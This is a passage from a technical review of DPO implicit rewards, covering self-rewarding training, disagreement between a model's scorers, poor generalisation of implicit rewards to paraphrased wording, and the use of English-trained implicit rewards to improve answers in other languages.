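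The method labels new answers without external feedback, but the first DPO run and the replayed pairs both supply outside judgements. Chen and colleagues' description of the method as working without external feedback is therefore accurate only for those labels. They also warn that a badly trained initial reward can make the whole process collapse.

### When a model's two scorers disagree

A model trained with DPO can score the same pair by written judgement and by implicit reward, and the two results often differ. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on Mistral-7B after each of three rounds of the original self-rewarding loop. The methods disagreed on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of newly generated pairs. Even on pairs the model had just trained on, they disagreed about 48% to 50% of the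 time.

Two scorers would also disagree on half of all pairs if both guessed independently, or if one was perfect and the other guessed, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether one or both are poor. Zhou and colleagues tested the scorers on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. For this model, the written judgement was right only about 50% of the time, and the implicit reward did better. The disagreement may therefore come mostly from written judgements that were close to guesses.

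The implicit reward in this experiment also had a different origin from the one Chen and colleagues used. The starting model had been trained on example answers and judging examples but not with DPO, and the reference was the pretrained Mistral-7B. At first, the score therefore measured which answers this training had made more likely. Preference training affected it only in the later rounds.

To make the scorers agree, the team turned both into probabilities. The implicit reward already gives one through σ. For the written judgement, the model reads both answers, and the team takes the probability it assigns to naming the first one as better, averaged over two prompts and both orders. Training then does two things:

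- When one scorer is more than 70% sure, an added loss pulls the other scorer towards it. If the implicit reward gives answer A an 80% chance and the written judgement gives it 55%, training pushes the written judgement up towards 80%. A further term favours confident predictions, so that the scorers can't agree simply by both settling at 50%.
- DPO uses a pair only when both scorers choose the same winner. The scorers relabel the pairs at every training step, so the labels change as the model does.

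Over three rounds with the new method, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92%. It reached 14.15% with the implicit reward alone, ended at 10.74% with the written judgement alone, and reached 15.91% with labels from Skywork-Reward, a strong explicit reward model. The new method also raised the win rate of an instruction-trained version from 22.06% to 35.02%. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed.

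The third round raised the win rate from 18.49% to 24.92%, and each half of the method produced most of that gain on its own. The win rate was 22.69% without the added loss and 22.43% without DPO on the agreed pairs. Zhou and colleagues explain the second result by saying that the added loss also trains the implicit reward, so it has the same objective as DPO. Average answer length doubled over the three rounds, although the length-controlled measure should remove most of the effect of length on the result.

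Agreement can still help filter labels. On RewardBench, the labels both scorers agreed on were more accurate than either scorer's labels alone. Filtering helps more when the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and about 84% of the agreed labels are right. If they make the same errors, they agree on every pair, but only 70% of the labels are right.

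Training the scorers to agree can make them agree on a wrong answer, because a confident wrong scorer can pull a correct one towards its mistake. This didn't appear to happen in the experiment. For the instruction-trained model, accuracy on agreed pairs rose over the rounds with the added loss and fell without it. But Zhou and colleagues could check this only because RewardBench supplied correct labels from outside the model. The two scorers share parameters and most of their training, so a model trained mainly on English preferences could misjudge a Swahili answer by both methods and show no disagreement.

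## Why implicit rewards misjudge unfamiliar wording

An implicit reward learns from the answers in its training pairs, so its value as a self-reward depends on how well it ranks answers that look different from those. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of implicit and explicit reward models on this point in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of scorer on the same English preference pairs, starting from the same three models: two sizes of Google's Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes or HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that people had ranked. Each scorer then ranked unseen pairs from its own collection and pairs from five others.

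On familiar data, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate, at 76.7% and 76.6% averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set. On the other collections, accuracy fell to 63.5% for the implicit reward and 66.3% for the explicit model, which won more than 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues put the implicit reward's deficit on shifted data at 3% on average and 7% at most. The explicit model also lost about ten points, so the type of scorer doesn't explain most of the drop.

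When Gemma-2B was trained on Arena votes, its implicit reward ranked UltraFeedback pairs slightly better than the explicit model did (67.0% against 66.2%). But when it was trained on HH-RLHF, its implicit reward did almost five percentage points worse than the explicit model on Arena votes. The team also changed prompts and answers separately, for example by training a scorer on summaries of Reddit posts and testing it on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse under both kinds of change.

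Errors in ranking also affected training. After a first DPO run on UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B had a length-controlled win rate of 10.09% against GPT-4. Two more rounds of DPO, on pairs of the model's own answers to new prompts, raised the win rate to 13.86% when the explicit reward model labelled the pairs, but only to 11.13% when the implicit reward did. Lin and colleagues report no margin of error for this comparison. Neither version subtracted a length penalty, which Chen and colleagues found crucial for implicit rewards, so including one might have narrowed the gap.

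### An explanation that failed

When Lin and colleagues published their results, some researchers suspected that the implicit reward was harder to learn than an explicit one. An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, while DPO raises the probability of writing them. In many tasks, models recognise good answers better than they produce them, a difference called the generation–verification gap. If the implicit reward had to learn both skills, it might perform worse than an explicit model on these tasks.

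Razin and colleagues proved that it does not have to learn both. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt. They showed that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even when

$$\pi(C(x)\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C(x)\mid x)$$

The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then rescaling all the probabilities so they sum to 1. The probability of a correct answer therefore never has to grow by more than a fixed factor.

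They tested this result on the graph puzzle described earlier. An explicit model trained on the same 1,000 pairs ranked 98.0% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the implicit reward's 99.3%. The model behind the implicit reward generated no correct routes, but this is less surprising than it sounds because it had only one attempt per graph. A random ordering of ten points traces a particular route about once in 181,000 tries, so even a model a hundred times more likely to succeed could easily find no correct route in 1,200 attempts.

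The puzzle is artificial, and the difficulty of writing good answers may still matter elsewhere. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may help explain why models trained with DPO sometimes write worse answers than models trained with RLHF, but they claim it doesn't explain the difference in reward accuracy.

They tested two other possible explanations on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An implicit reward uses the model's internal state at every token, while an explicit reward model normally uses only the state at the end, so they built an explicit model that averages over all tokens. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change closed the gap.

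### How one training step changes other scores

Razin and colleagues favour an explanation based on how each score is calculated. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the whole prompt and answer by a list of learned weights, $u$, and adds up the results. The implicit reward instead depends on the probability of each token in the answer. The model calculates that probability by comparing the representation of the text before the token with a separate list of weights for every token in its vocabulary.

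Suppose training takes one small step on a pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$. The question is how this step changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. For an explicit model the change is:

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is a hidden representation, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to measure how well they align. The score of the new answer rises if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's. The words themselves don't appear in the formula, so a paraphrase's score also rises if its representation is nearly the same as the winner's.

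For an implicit reward, the change is approximately:

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\, g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_w)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{w,<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_l)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{l,<l}}\big\rangle\Big]$$

The sums compare every position $k$ in the new answer with every position $l$ in the training answer. Similar representations still matter, but a coefficient $\rho$ now multiplies each comparison, and it depends on the tokens at the two positions. Write $p$ for the model's next-token probabilities at position $k$ of the new answer, and $q$ for those at position $l$ of a training answer $v$. Then:

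$$\rho_{k,l}(v)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_l]-q(\bar y_k)-p(v_l)+\sum_t p(t)\,q(t)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and "no" 0.1, and that the training winner contains "yes". The final sum is 0.42. If the new answer also has "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, and its score rises. If the new answer has "certainly", the coefficient is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, and its score falls.

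Synonyms compete for probability because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Making "yes" more likely takes probability away from other words that could replace it, often its synonyms. Training can therefore lower the reward of a good answer because it means the same as the preferred answer but uses different words.

Both formulas assume that training changes only the final weights and leaves the hidden representations fixed. Ordinary training changes both, which adds terms that depend on the model's architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues therefore use experiments to show that the effect still occurs in ordinary training.

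### When every token is new

Under stronger assumptions, the implicit reward depends entirely on tokens. Razin and colleagues consider one-token training answers, again with fixed representations, and assume that both kinds of scorer can rank all the training pairs correctly. On pairs of one-token answers that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50%, however long training continues and however good the representations are.

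DPO depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers. When each answer is a single token, this difference involves only the weights of those two tokens, so training never changes the weights of a token that is absent from the training answers. Two absent tokens therefore keep equal implicit rewards, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking. The explicit model, by contrast, eventually ranks correctly at least every new pair that falls on the right side of the widest-margin boundary between training winners and losers.

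This may seem to contradict Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, who proved that DPO can generalise to new examples with high probability. Their opening case is a model that reads a statement and answers "Yes" or "No" according to whether a cautious person would say it. The statements are new at test time, but the answers are the same two words. In the one-token version of Im and Li's analysis, each training pair $i$ changes the gap between the rewards of a new pair in proportion to

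$$(\tilde y_w-\tilde y_l)^{\top}(y_{w,i}-y_{l,i})\;\times\;g(\tilde x)^{\top}g(x_i)$$

The first factor, in which each $y$ marks a single token in the vocabulary, equals 2 when the new pair has the same winning and losing tokens as the training pair, and 0 when the two pairs share no tokens. The second factor measures how similar the two prompts are. The two results are therefore consistent, since an implicit reward can generalize a preference to new questions without generalizing it to new answers.

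Real answers are long and share many tokens with the training data, and real training changes the representations, so the theorem doesn't predict 50% accuracy in practice.

### Paraphrased answers

Paraphrasing and translation are token-level shifts because they change the wording but keep the meaning. Razin and colleagues first tested such a shift in a small, controlled experiment, with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The winners were four handwritten answers that expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the losers were four that expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". The team trained both kinds of scorer on 80 prompts, using four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

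The explicit models and the implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. The team then replaced those answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards were right on about 2% of pairs, for both old and new prompts.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards were systematically wrong. The choice of phrases may have contributed, because both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", which in training opened only answers that expressed disagreement. A scorer that had learned to penalise that opening would get the paraphrases backwards. That would still be reliance on surface wording, which the experiment set out to test, but it means the 2% result shows that an implicit reward can fail this badly without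 showing that it usually does.

### Translated answers and new subjects

In the larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained scorers from six instruction-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ordinary chat. They tested the scorers on 200 other pairs from the dataset, on versions of the same answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish, and on mathematics and code.

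The table includes a third scorer, trained on the same pairs. Its input is the prompt, the answer and a question about whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes". This is close to a one-word written judgement. All figures are reward accuracies averaged over the six models, with three training runs of each.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Yes/no judge | Implicit reward |
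|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original English | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French answers | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish answers | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |

The implicit reward was the least accurate scorer on all four versions of UltraFeedback. The explicit model beat it in all 18 comparisons on the paraphrases, 16 of 18 in Spanish and 13 of 18 in French, and most of the remaining comparisons were within one percentage point. The explicit model's lead was nearly 11 points on the original and paraphrased English answers, but 5.0 in Spanish and only 2.9 in French. With 200 test pairs, the French difference could partly be due to which pairs the team drew.

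The ten-point deficit on the original answers conflicts with the tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. Razin and colleagues suggest that even new pairs from the same collection are a mild token-level shift, because they share the structure of the training pairs but not their wording. The shift may have hurt more here because there was less training data. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, roughly 50 times as many, which would leave fewer wordings unfamiliar.

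The implicit reward matched or beat the explicit model on new subjects. After training on general chat, it led by 22 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and by almost 8 on code, and it tied on RewardMATH, a collection of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The lead also depends on the training data. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2B's implicit reward led on RewardBench's reasoning questions after training on Arena votes (73.6% against 62.0%) but trailed after training on UltraFeedback (71.7% against 83.0%).

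The weakness is clearer when the training data is mathematics. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model and an implicit reward on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs, and both ranked about 97% of unseen RewardMATH pairs correctly. On the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, which have a different style, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. The implicit reward trained on general chat had scored 73.7% on those same pairs, so training on mathematics made it less accurate, apparently because it learned features specific to RewardMATH's solutions.

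### Follow-ups in 2026

A later, less controlled comparison ranks the implicit reward similarly. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes an implicit reward from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO. This reward averaged 55.4, compared with 61.9 to 70.0 for four explicit reward models of similar size. The models had different training data, so the benchmark can't show how much of the difference comes from using an implicit reward.

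Other researchers use implicit rewards to score parts of an answer, and generalisation is a concern there too. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) takes it as established that token-by-token implicit rewards fit their training data but often generalise poorly. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points to a mismatch that arises only with partial answers, because the scorer is trained on labels for complete answers but then has to rate unfinished ones.

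### What changes in another language

Translation reduced the implicit reward's accuracy less than paraphrasing did, even though translation replaces nearly every token. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points on the paraphrases, compared with 3.0 in French and 3.4 in Spanish.

The formula for $\rho$ offers a possible reason. An English synonym competes with the training winner's word for the same probability, which makes the coefficient negative. A French word in a French sentence mostly doesn't compete with that word, because the model gives high probability to French words there and to English words in the training answer. The two sets of probabilities barely overlap, so every term in the coefficient is close to zero. If this is right, English preference training tends to leave the scores of French answers nearly unchanged instead of pushing them in the wrong direction.

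That alone would not explain an accuracy above 60%. Some useful information must carry over to the French answers in other ways, perhaps through changes in the hidden representations, which Razin and colleagues did not hold fixed in their experiments. Names, numbers, punctuation and relative length also survive translation, so an implicit reward that has learned to favour long answers can still favour them in French. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. If the accuracy came mainly from length, it would be a poor basis for self-reward.

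An explicit reward model doesn't solve the problem either. It lost 10.7 points in French and 9.0 in Spanish, about three times as much as the implicit reward, and stayed ahead only because it started much higher. Its score depends on the hidden representations, so it should carry over to another language only to the extent that the model represents an answer and its translation similarly. The yes/no judge lost the least of the three from paraphrasing, and it lost about half as much as the explicit model from translation.

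Some of the loss may come from the test pairs. GPT-4.1 could have improved clumsy writing in the losing answers, which would make the original preference harder to recover. When the team checked the paraphrases, GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of 400 as possibly changing the meaning, but the paper describes no such check for the translations.

The team also translated only the answers, so the scorers rated French and Spanish answers to English prompts. The cross-lingual reward, which researchers use to carry English preferences into other languages, uses the same pairing. A French user's prompt would normally be in French, and these figures don't show how accurate an implicit reward is in that case. French and Spanish are also easy choices because they share an alphabet and many word pieces with English and are common in training data. Thai and Swahili are much less common there, and any of the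 three scorers could misjudge answers in these languages if the model represents them poorly.

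## Applying an English implicit reward to other languages

Preferences learned from English pairs could be useful in Spanish or Thai if the resulting implicit reward can pick out good answers in those languages. Yang and colleagues tried this in their 2025 paper on implicit cross-lingual rewarding. They had a Llama model whose preference training was entirely in English answer prompts in several languages, then trained it on the answers that its own implicit reward ranked highest and lowest. When scoring an answer, they replaced the prompt with its English version, so only the answer was in the target language.

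### One round of training

Other researchers made the starting model, Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, by training Meta's pretrained Llama-3-8B on example conversations and then running DPO on UltraFeedback. The reference model is the version from just before DPO. Yang and colleagues picked these models because their training data are public. Many developers don't disclose theirs, so a model that seems to have learned its preferences in English may also have been trained on preference pairs in other languages.

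The team took 3,000 English prompts from UltraFeedback and used Google Translate to put them into Spanish, Russian, German and French. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes ten answers to each prompt in each of the five languages.
2. The team computes the implicit reward of every answer under the English version of its prompt. If the answer should be in another language, a prefix tells the model to use only that language unless the prompt asks for a different one.
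3. They subtract a penalty for length.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. The pair keeps its prompt in the target language, so the English version affects only the scoring.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs from all five languages, and the new model starts the next round.

One round therefore involves 150,000 answers and at most 15,000 pairs. The team ran two rounds, with this loss for each pair:

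$$-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The second term is ordinary DPO, which only has to widen the gap between the two answers. It can do this while making both less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. The first term counteracts this by rewarding the model for making the winner more likely. The reference in this loss is the model from the start of the round, but the reference for scoring answers is always the model from before the English DPO run.

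### Three ways to apply the English reward

Yang and colleagues compared the cross-lingual reward with two alternatives. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the prompt in the target language, $x^{\mathrm{en}}$ for its English version, $P_\ell$ for the prefix that names the language, and $T(y)$ for an English translation of the answer, which the model writes itself. The three rewards are:

$$R_{\text{cross-lingual}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid P_\ell+x^{\mathrm{en}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid P_\ell+x^{\mathrm{en}})}-\alpha|y|$$

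$$R_{\text{multilingual}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x^{\ell})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x^{\ell})}-\alpha|y|$$

$$R_{\text{translate}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(T(y)\mid x^{\mathrm{en}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(T(y)\mid x^{\mathrm{en}})}-\alpha|y|$$

The multilingual reward is the simplest because it scores an answer under the prompt that produced it. It works only if the English preferences carry over to the new language in both the prompt and the answer. The cross-lingual reward requires them to carry over only in the answer. The translate-to-English reward doesn't require them to carry over at all, because the model scores both the prompt and the answer in English. All three rewards are identical for English answers.

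Like Chen and colleagues, the team set the length penalty $\alpha$ to even out the average lengths of winning and losing answers, but did so separately for each language. The penalty can change which answer wins. Suppose two Spanish answers have implicit rewards of 4.0 and 3.6 and lengths of 1,200 and 800 characters. With $\alpha$ = 0.002 per character, the penalties are 2.4 and 1.6, so the shorter answer wins 2.0 to 1.6.

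### How often the rewards agree with GPT-4o

To check the labels, the team sampled 100 pairs from each language that were built with the cross-lingual reward and had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each pair. The last row of the table shows an explicit reward model with 13 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023.

| Scorer | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
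|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual reward | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Multilingual reward | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Translate-to-English reward | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Explicit reward model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The averages include English, where the first three rewards are the same. Over the other four languages, the cross-lingual reward averages 0.65, the multilingual reward 0.56, the translate-to-English reward 0.47 and the explicit model 0.62.

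With only 100 pairs per language, most differences within a single language could be due to chance. Pooling the four target languages gives 400 pairs, enough to show a difference in accuracy between the cross-lingual reward and the multilingual one, but not between the cross-lingual reward and the explicit model. Yang and colleagues nevertheless present their reward as more accurate than the explicit model. The translate-to-English reward does no better than guessing.

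An explicit reward model may therefore score answers just as well when one is available. *CroCo* (2026) uses a single explicit reward model to score the policy's answers in seven European languages, based on earlier evidence that reward models trained in English transfer well to other languages.

The accuracy of 0.65 probably overstates how well the cross-lingual reward would rank two ordinary answers, because each test pair consists of the answers that the same reward scored highest and lowest out of ten. If the scores and the true quality of answers both follow bell curves, the highest and lowest of ten scores are about 2.7 times as far apart as two scores picked at random. A scorer that is right on 65% of these extreme pairs would then be right on only about 56% of random ones. DPO trains on the extreme pairs, so 65% is the relevant figure for this method, but the reward can't be assumed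 to be as accurate in other uses.

The choice of pairs may also have favoured the cross-lingual reward over the other scorers. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the other scorers ranked the same pairs or their own. If they ranked the same ones, only the cross-lingual reward benefited from large gaps between its scores. Yang and colleagues also don't explain how they counted ties, which GPT-4o could declare. If ties count as errors, guessing would score below 0.5 and all the accuracies are somewhat too low.

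The translate-to-English reward did worst, even though its input looks most like the data from which the model learned its preferences. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorts the answers. It could also hide some of the faults that GPT-4o, as judge, was told to look for, which were answers in the wrong language, incorrect grammar and unnatural wording. If the model answers a Spanish prompt in English, translation leaves the answer unchanged, and it may score well. Translation can also turn clumsy Spanish into passable English.

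The same judging rules make the cross-lingual reward's accuracy harder to interpret. Its prefix names the target language, which might help it reject answers in the wrong language. If the test pairs included many such answers, part of the 0.65 accuracy would come from recognising the language rather than judging the content. Yang and colleagues give no breakdown that would settle this.

### What one round with each reward changed

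The team also trained the model for one round with each reward and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures below are averages over Spanish, Russian, German and French.

| Reward used for training | Reward accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Translate-to-English | 0.47 | 7.3% | 11.9% |
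| Multilingual | 0.56 | 12.5% | 18.6% |
| Cross-lingual | 0.65 | 15.5% | 20.7% |

This comparison is the best evidence that the labels themselves matter. Chen and colleagues suspected from their English experiments that training on a model's own recent answers might improve it even with poor labels. All three runs here used the same prompts, starting model and training method. The model got worse on the length-controlled measure when the labels were no better than guesses, and results improved as reward accuracy rose. The multilingual reward still produced most of the gain in the plain win rate, so the advantage of using English prompts is clearer after adjusting for length.

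The multilingual reward raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.11 points in French, 1.27 in Spanish and 0.49 in Russian, and lowered it by 0.05 in German. Yang and colleagues conclude that this reward depends on how well the model already handles a language. The gains follow the same order as the starting scores, but those scores ranged only from 10.17% to 11.56%, about the spread expected from chance with 805 prompts. French and Spanish started almost level but ended three points apart. Without the length adjustment, the German win rate rose from 11.87% to 17.33%.

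English results varied too, even though all three runs used the same English preference pairs. The length-controlled win rate was 20.46% with the cross-lingual reward, 19.87% with the multilingual one and 18.37% with the translate-to-English one. Yang and colleagues think this shows that poor labels in other languages can hurt English performance. The best and worst runs differ by only about two points, so the effect is uncertain.

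### Results after two rounds

Over two rounds with the cross-lingual reward, the average length-controlled win rate across all five languages rose from 12.27% to 16.52% and then to 18.24%. German improved the most (from 10.17% to 17.92%) and English the least (from 17.24% to 21.19%). French did not improve in the second round. The average plain win rate rose by 12.72 points, more than twice the length-controlled gain, but answers also grew by a third despite the length penalty, so much of the plain gain may come from longer answers.

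Results were similar on a multilingual version of MT-Bench, where GPT-4o's average score rose from 6.20 to 6.77 out of 10, with the largest gain in Spanish (5.96 to 6.96). Scores on tests of knowledge and common sense barely changed, with accuracy on translated versions of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, going from 53.5% to 53.6%. The training seems to have changed how the model answers without adding to what it knows.

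The model made most of this progress with few prompts. After one round, its average length-controlled win rate was 15.91% with 1,000 prompts per language, 16.52% with 3,000, and 17.74% with 5,000. It is hard to learn much of a language from 1,000 preference pairs, so the pairs more likely taught the model to use abilities it already had.

Yang and colleagues also report that their final model outperformed several instruction-trained models of similar size, whose developers had used far more human preference data. Its average of 18.24% was almost the same as the 18.10% of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The final model beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 4.5 points on average, but only because Llama scored 6.37% in Russian and 7.74% in German, where it often fails badly. Llama was still ahead in English and Spanish.

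The method also worked on a model whose English preference training used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labeled desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. Over two rounds, the model's average length-controlled win rate in the four target languages rose from 11.4% to 15.3%, while its English rate stayed close to 15%. This suggests that the other languages can improve without steady improvement in English, although Yang and colleagues argue that such improvement is crucial because it strengthens the reward for the other languages.

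### Bengali, Swahili and Thai

Spanish, Russian, German and French are well represented in training data. A separate training run used the same starting model with English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with plain win rates in brackets.

| Language | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 10.29% (14.17%) | 21.52% (27.83%) | 23.19% (29.55%) |
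| Bengali | 2.95% (4.35%) | 5.85% (10.23%) | 7.85% (14.09%) |
| Swahili | 2.61% (3.43%) | 2.82% (4.98%) | 3.21% (6.28%) |
| English | 17.24% (17.35%) | 21.96% (24.48%) | 17.68% (32.06%) |

Thai improved more than any of the four languages in the main experiment, so distance from English doesn't rule out a large gain. Bengali's plain win rate more than tripled, but from a very low base. Swahili's plain win rate rose by the equivalent of about 23 wins on 805 prompts, and its length-controlled gain of 0.6 points is too small to distinguish from chance. Yang and colleagues describe the method as effective in all these languages, which overstates the Swahili result.

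English lost nearly all its length-controlled gain in the second round, but its plain win rate kept rising, so the plain win rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The team suggests that length preferences from the other languages may have carried over to English.

We can't tell why Swahili improved so little, because the paper gives reward accuracies only for the five languages of the main experiment. The implicit reward may have ranked Swahili answers badly, or all ten answers to a typical prompt may have been poor. In the second case, even a perfect scorer would have helped little, because the method can make a model's better answers more common but can't add good Swahili that the model never writes.

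*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on nine base models and finds that training in one language usually transfers well to others. Transfer is weaker for languages such as Swahili and Telugu, where training data in the language itself brings larger benefits. English is often not the best language to transfer from. For two of the Qwen3 models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other language did.

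Labels from a stronger source don't guarantee an improvement either. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-chat translate 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs and ran DPO on the translations together with the English originals. They compared the trained model with the same model before preference training, so a win rate below 50% means the model got worse. For Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate was 65.0% in Korean and 60.2% in Chinese, but 46.2% in Swahili and 34.8% in Bengali.

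Their own method gives the model more to compare. For each target-language prompt, it ranks four answers in this order:

1. the better answer in the target language
2. the better answer in English
3. the worse answer in the target language
4. the worse answer in English

Training then minimises a weighted sum over all six pairs that these four answers form:

$$\sum_{i\text{ ranked above }j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

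Here $s$ is an answer's implicit reward, and the weight $\Delta_{ij}$ depends on the two answers' intended ranks and their ranks under the current scores. Without its weight, each term is the ordinary DPO loss, since $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$. An added term raises the probability of the best target-language answer, as in the method of Yang and colleagues.

This raised Llama-3-8B to 61.8% in Swahili and 53.9% in Bengali. Two other models stayed below 50% in Bengali, and one of them was also below 50% in Swahili. Every preference label comes from the original UltraFeedback pairs, so the method isn't self-reward. Still, it suggests that English answers can be useful as direct comparisons during training, whereas the cross-lingual reward uses English only in the scoring prompt. Lee and colleagues did not test the two methods against each other, and gpt-5-chat both translated their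 training data and judged the results.

### The length penalty and the fixed reference model

As in the English experiments of Chen and colleagues, the length penalty made a large difference. After one round, the average length-controlled win rate was 16.52% with the penalty and 14.25% without it, so the penalty more than doubled the gain. Answers averaged 2,024 characters with the penalty and 2,474 without it. Without the penalty, the English rate fell slightly below its starting level. The penalty made the largest difference in French, where the rate was 17.08% with it and 12.70% without it.

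The second round tested the choice of reference model for scoring. Call the version before English DPO $\pi_I$, the starting model $\pi_0$ and the model after one round $\pi_1$. The reward in the second round uses the ratio between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_I$, whose logarithm has two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_I(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_I(y\mid x)}$$

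After round one, the implicit reward combines the original reward, which came from the English preference pairs, with the change produced by training on the model's own labels. If the reference model moves forward by one round, the original reward drops out, and the model scores its answers only by that change.

With the fixed reference, the average length-controlled win rate reached 18.24%. With the previous model as the reference, it reached 16.74%, slightly above the 16.52% from the first round. The fixed reference did better in all five languages, though by only 0.2 points in Spanish and French. The paper gives $\pi_1$ as the previous-model reference, but $\pi_1$ is also the policy at that stage, so every answer would get an implicit reward of zero. Yang and colleagues presumably mean $\pi_0$.

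Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a moving reference lets the reward drift towards the model's own changing preferences, including a bias towards long answers. This fits the earlier English results, where Chen and colleagues updated the reference every round and lost most of their gains in the third. Yang and colleagues stopped after two rounds, so we don't know whether a fixed reference would prevent a later decline.

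### Comparison with the tests on translated answers

These results agree fairly well with those of Razin and colleagues, even though that study found that implicit rewards perform poorly on unfamiliar wording. Razin and colleagues paired translated answers with English prompts, as the cross-lingual reward does apart from its prefix and length penalty, and accuracy fell by about three points. In Yang and colleagues' figures, accuracy is two points lower in French than in English and ten points lower in Spanish. Given the small samples, both sets of results are consistent with a modest loss when only the answer changes language.

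The absolute figures aren't comparable, because almost everything else differed. Yang and colleagues used a model that had trained on about 30 times as many preference pairs and wrote its own answers in each language. GPT-4o then judged those answers directly, whereas Razin and colleagues carried over the preferences from the English pairs.

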